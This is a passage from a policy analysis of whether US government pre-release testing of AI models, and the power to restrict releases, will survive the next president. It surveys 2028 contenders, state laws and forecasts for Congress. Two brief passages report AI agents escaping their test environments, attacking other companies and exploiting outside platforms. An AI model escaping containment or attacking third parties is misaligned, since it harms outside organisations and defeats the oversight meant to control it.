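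Critics doubt that the suspicion is sincere. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls it a half-sceptical act and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. If other candidates copy it, a Republican primary could produce a lot of hostility towards AI companies but no commitment to test their models.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has disagreed with Trump more openly. On 18 September, Turner (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s the only ‘guardrail’ needed for AI data centers* that DeSantis still wanted controls on AI. He has also attacked the White House over the possibility that it would block state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. The administration reportedly helped to kill AI bills in two Republican states, including his own. Rubio does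 not appear to have said publicly whether the government should test models before release.

Republican populism about AI may do little to advance pre-release review. In February, Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026) reported that some Republican candidates were campaigning on lost jobs, energy costs and anger at the industry. A president could respond to those complaints by restricting data centres without changing the rules on releases.

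### A Democratic successor

Democratic contenders took much firmer positions in September 2026 than they had in August. Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Only one answered directly, and about half, including Newsom, Buttigieg and Kamala Harris, didn't reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising the idea, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

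Two weeks later a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of at least 22 politicians who responded within a day with calls for legislation, all but three of them Democrats. Representative Ro Khanna of California made the most far-reaching proposal, a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, with "criminal penalties for the release of models without certification". In effect, developers would need a licence to release a model. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a regulatory system that let research continue "in a way that doesn’t destroy us". On 13 September Buttigieg said on television that AI "of course" threatened humanity, and he too pointed to nuclear energy and aviation as models for regulation.

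Those comparisons imply approval before use, since an airliner can't carry passengers until the government certifies its design. But Buttigieg could have meant something looser, such as a specialist agency that investigates accidents. Candidates have good reason to be vague about this two years before an election.

Governors have had to sign or veto AI bills. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the weaker SB 53 a year later. In September 2026 he also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft further recommendations, including one for a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributed the change to public alarm after AI agents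 from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. State officials could also order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, wrote that this power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. That would make it narrower than the Commerce directive in one respect. The government says Anthropic had refused a request, which is disputed, but Commerce did not have to prove the refusal.

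Newsom won't have to decide whether to sign any of this, because his term ends in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom urged Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum standard. A governor takes less risk by endorsing a plan as he leaves office than by signing it and facing the response of the companies it binds. His choice of advisers may be better evidence of what he would do as president. Of the four named experts, Alondra Nelson ran Biden's science office for a time and Rob Reich advised the US AI Safety Institute, so a Newsom administration could begin with people who know the federal testing programme.

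Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). It also adds reporting duties, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), which describes the law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. At the signing, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". The audits go beyond what SB 53 requires, but they examine companies and do not require approval of each new model.

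Others have concentrated on data centres. Ocasio-Cortez leads a House bill to pause their construction, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting AI itself. Harris was vice president when Biden imposed his reporting duty, which suggests she has at least some tolerance for compulsory rules. Neither she nor Ossoff appears to have said anything recently about testing models before release.

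Democrats also have a reason to hold back. In December 2025, Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) described one camp that wanted the party to embrace AI to beat China and win the jobs that data centres bring. The alarm of September 2026 weakened that camp, though a president responsible for economic growth might find its arguments more attractive than a candidate does. The party is still working out its programme. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group began a new effort in November to answer voters' concerns before 2028.

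| Contender | Date in 2026 | Testing before release | Power to restrict a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | 14 September | — | Rejects a slowdown | — |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | 18 September | Wants controls, form unclear | — | Objects to blocking it |
| Marco Rubio (R) | — | — | — | — |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | 18 November | Compulsory and independent | Emergency shutdown by the state | Wants Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a floor |
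| JB Pritzker (D) | 6 July | Yearly audits of companies | — | Signed one, wants a federal equivalent |
| Ro Khanna (D) | September | Certification by an agency | Criminal penalties for uncertified releases | — |
| Pete Buttigieg (D) | 13 September | Regulation like that of aviation | Implied by the comparison | — |
| Chris Murphy (D) | September | Wants a regulatory system | — | — |
| Harris, Ossoff, Ocasio-Cortez (D) | — | — | — | — |

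A dash means that the contender has taken no position in the statements and laws described above.

Newsom said in November that Trump "leaves AI regulation up to the companies themselves", although federal officials had taken two models offline in June and decided which customers could use a third. None of these Democrats appears to have said whether they would keep the review order. A president who campaigned against Trump's inaction might replace the order with their own and continue much of the same testing.

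### Arguments that the policy will last

An office that tests models for several years acquires trained staff, secure computers and contacts at each developer. A new president who closed it would lose those, probably after hearing in classified briefings what the latest tests had found. But CAISI is small and has a small budget, so a hostile president could cut its funding without a public fight. Still, it survived 2025, when the incoming administration had strong political reasons to close it. That is good evidence that testing can outlast a change of president, but not that a power to stop releases would, because using that power takes only a lawyer and a letter and doesn't require an office that would help preserve it.

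Developers also adapt to government review. Once a company has scheduled a month for it and built the secure storage needed to follow the framework, it saves less by stopping than it spent to start. But competition may make this habit fragile. If every leading lab waits 30 days, none loses ground to the others. A lab that skips the review gains a month, which can be enough to take the lead, and its competitors must then choose between skipping it too and falling behind. Voluntary review is therefore stable only while each company expects the others to take part, or expects officials to punish the first that doesn't. In 2026 the Commerce directive created that expectation. A president could undo the arrangement by publicly giving up such directives, without revoking anything.

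Rivalry with China gives both parties a reason to care about powerful models, and it won't end in 2029. It is a strong argument for quick testing and for controls on foreign access, but a weak one for holding a model back from Americans. A president worried about Chinese spies would want to know what a model can do and who is using it, but might refuse to delay an American release because Chinese developers would not be waiting. Vance already argues that heavy regulation would help China.

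By January 2029, AI models will have had two more years of development. Newsom's office counted dozens of incidents in 2026 in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If more capable models cause more serious incidents, any president will come under pressure to intervene, including one who campaigned against it. Trump's reversal is the best example. However, more capable models would also be more valuable to the economy and the armed forces, so delaying them would do more harm. Chatham House adds that restrictions immediately before release do not slow frontier development. If the worst dangers come from models that companies use internally, the next president might move the checks to an earlier stage and let pre-release review lapse.

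### Arguments that it will not

The next president can quickly withdraw the review order, NSPM-11 and the order against state laws, which is the simplest argument that the policy will not last. But withdrawing the orders would not necessarily end the work done under them, since testing continued after Biden's order ended.

An unpublished framework binds nobody, and few people will defend it, because voters can't miss a protection they have never read and companies excluded from the briefings have no reason to want it kept. But secrecy could also help the framework survive. A Republican president who wanted the testing but did not want to defend it to accelerationists could leave the framework in force without mentioning it. A Democratic president would find that harder after a Democratic Congress had spent two years demanding its publication.

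Many Democrats and at least some Republicans think the administration used its powers against a company it disliked. People who hold this view may expect either that Democrats will restrict a model from a company close to Trump, or that the two parties will agree to limit powers that each fears the other will use. Retaliation is more likely than repeal, because a repeal would require a president to sign a bill giving up a power they had just acquired, whereas the commerce secretary alone could use it. Fear of retaliation might restrain both parties for a while, but that restraint would probably end after a serious incident.

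Courts are the most plausible source of a lasting limit. A ruling that remote use of a model is not an export would take away most of the Commerce Department's power over closed models, though not its power over weights sent abroad. But a future administration could avoid such a ruling by winning concessions quickly and lifting the order, as happened in 2026. Congress could also restore the lost power by passing the Remote Access Security Act or a similar bill. An adverse ruling would not affect voluntary testing.

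Chatham House objects more broadly that control exercised in this way is too erratic to become settled policy. It notes that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. Allies and investors who went through this have reason to ask the next president for more predictable policy, but a president could provide that by publishing rules as easily as by abandoning control.

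Together, these arguments suggest that testing is more likely to survive than any particular order. They are more evenly balanced on whether the power to restrict a release will survive. That power is easy to keep and to misuse, and it has not yet been tested in court.

### Forecasts for Congress before 2029

A federal law passed before January 2029 would change what the next president inherits, but forecasters disagree sharply about whether one will pass. Hashim (2026) made the most confident prediction in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* on 4 November, the day after the midterms. He suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill that sets tough safety standards, requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, and narrowly preempts state law.

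Hashim argues that Democrats would need only about four Republican senators to end debate, and that the scale of the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He expects members of Congress to fear AI industry money less after the industry's largest network lost in South Carolina, and AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. He also argues that Trump hates losing and might blame the advisers who had steered him towards light regulation, so Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Hashim admits that with Trump "nothing is certain".

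The step about money is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the groups favouring safeguards "won big", but Public First's side won only two of its four competitive contests in November. The last step matters most, because Democrats can't override a veto without many Republicans. It depends on guessing the mood of Trump, who had spent September calling the danger a hoax.

Others think the veto will decide the matter. In September, before the size of the Democratic victory was known, Basu wrote that consensus on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year and probably through early 2029, whichever party won Congress. He cited the distance between a president who wanted no brakes and Democrats who had not agreed on a plan. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, expected more pressure for regulation after the election but noted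 that Trump kept his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued on 13 November that because a bill must get past Trump, Congress has an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours light rules, but his argument doesn't depend on that preference.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on Trump. If Congress had an 80% chance of passing a bill with compulsory testing, and Trump had a 25% chance of letting it become law, the chance of a statute, leaving aside a veto override, would be 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. Making passage certain would raise that only to 25%, while doubling the chance that Trump accepts the bill would raise it to 40%. Hashim's evidence is mostly about whether Congress would pass a bill, and the sceptics' evidence is mostly about whether Trump would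 accept it, so they could both be right. On the public record, a narrow law on reporting or audits looks more likely before 2029 than compulsory approval of models.

In late November, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that Republicans were trying to lock in light AI regulation before the Democratic majorities took their seats. Such a statute would be hard for a Democratic president to repeal after 2029. But it would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats had little reason to provide them a few weeks before taking control.

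The states will probably keep legislating whatever Congress does. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December 2026) predicted that the midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want preemption and gives Democrats more bargaining power.

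None of these forecasters gave a probability. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms do not appear to have published one for what a successor would do with pre-release review, although markets gave odds on individual Senate races in the midterms. A useful forecast would cover events that anyone could check. It could estimate the probability that a federal office tests an unreleased American model during 2029 and, separately, that the review order is still in force on 20 January 2030, since either could easily happen without the other.

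In *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, already calls AI the number-one issue of the 2028 election. He also concedes that the campaign's defining questions may not be apparent yet, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including his. The rules for releasing models probably changed few votes in 2026, but a serious incident in 2028 could make them matter to more voters within weeks.

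### The four parts under each party

The grid below assumes that Congress passes no major AI law before January 2029. If Hashim is right, testing and the power to restrict a release would rest on a statute, and the successor's party would matter less. High confidence means at least four chances in five, moderate means about two in three, and low means a little better than even. These confidence levels are judgements based on the evidence in the last column, and the whole grid would need revising after a major incident.

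| Part of the policy | Successor | Likely direction | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Republican | Continues, voluntary and focused on security | Moderate | Testing survived 2025; security agencies use the models themselves |
| | Democratic | Continues, with an attempt to make it compulsory | High that it continues, moderate on compulsion | Biden's record; statements by Newsom and Khanna |
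| Power to restrict a release | Republican | Kept in reserve and seldom used | Low | The Commerce directive set an example; Vance rejects a slowdown |
| | Democratic | Kept, with published standards | Moderate | Newsom's shutdown plan and Khanna's certification; courts could narrow it |
| Federal limits on state law | Republican | Still sought, with resistance from governors | Moderate | Repeated attempts since 2025; DeSantis's objections |
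| | Democratic | Trump's order revoked; narrow preemption possible in a federal bargain | High on the order, low on the bargain | Newsom wants California's framework adopted nationally or used as a floor; House Democrats rejected a three-year override |
| General preference for light regulation | Republican | Continues, with exceptions for security | Moderate | Vance's statements since February 2025; populists pull the other way |
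| | Democratic | Ends in principle, and only partly in practice | Moderate | September's statements; Democratic governors weakened or vetoed the strongest state bills |
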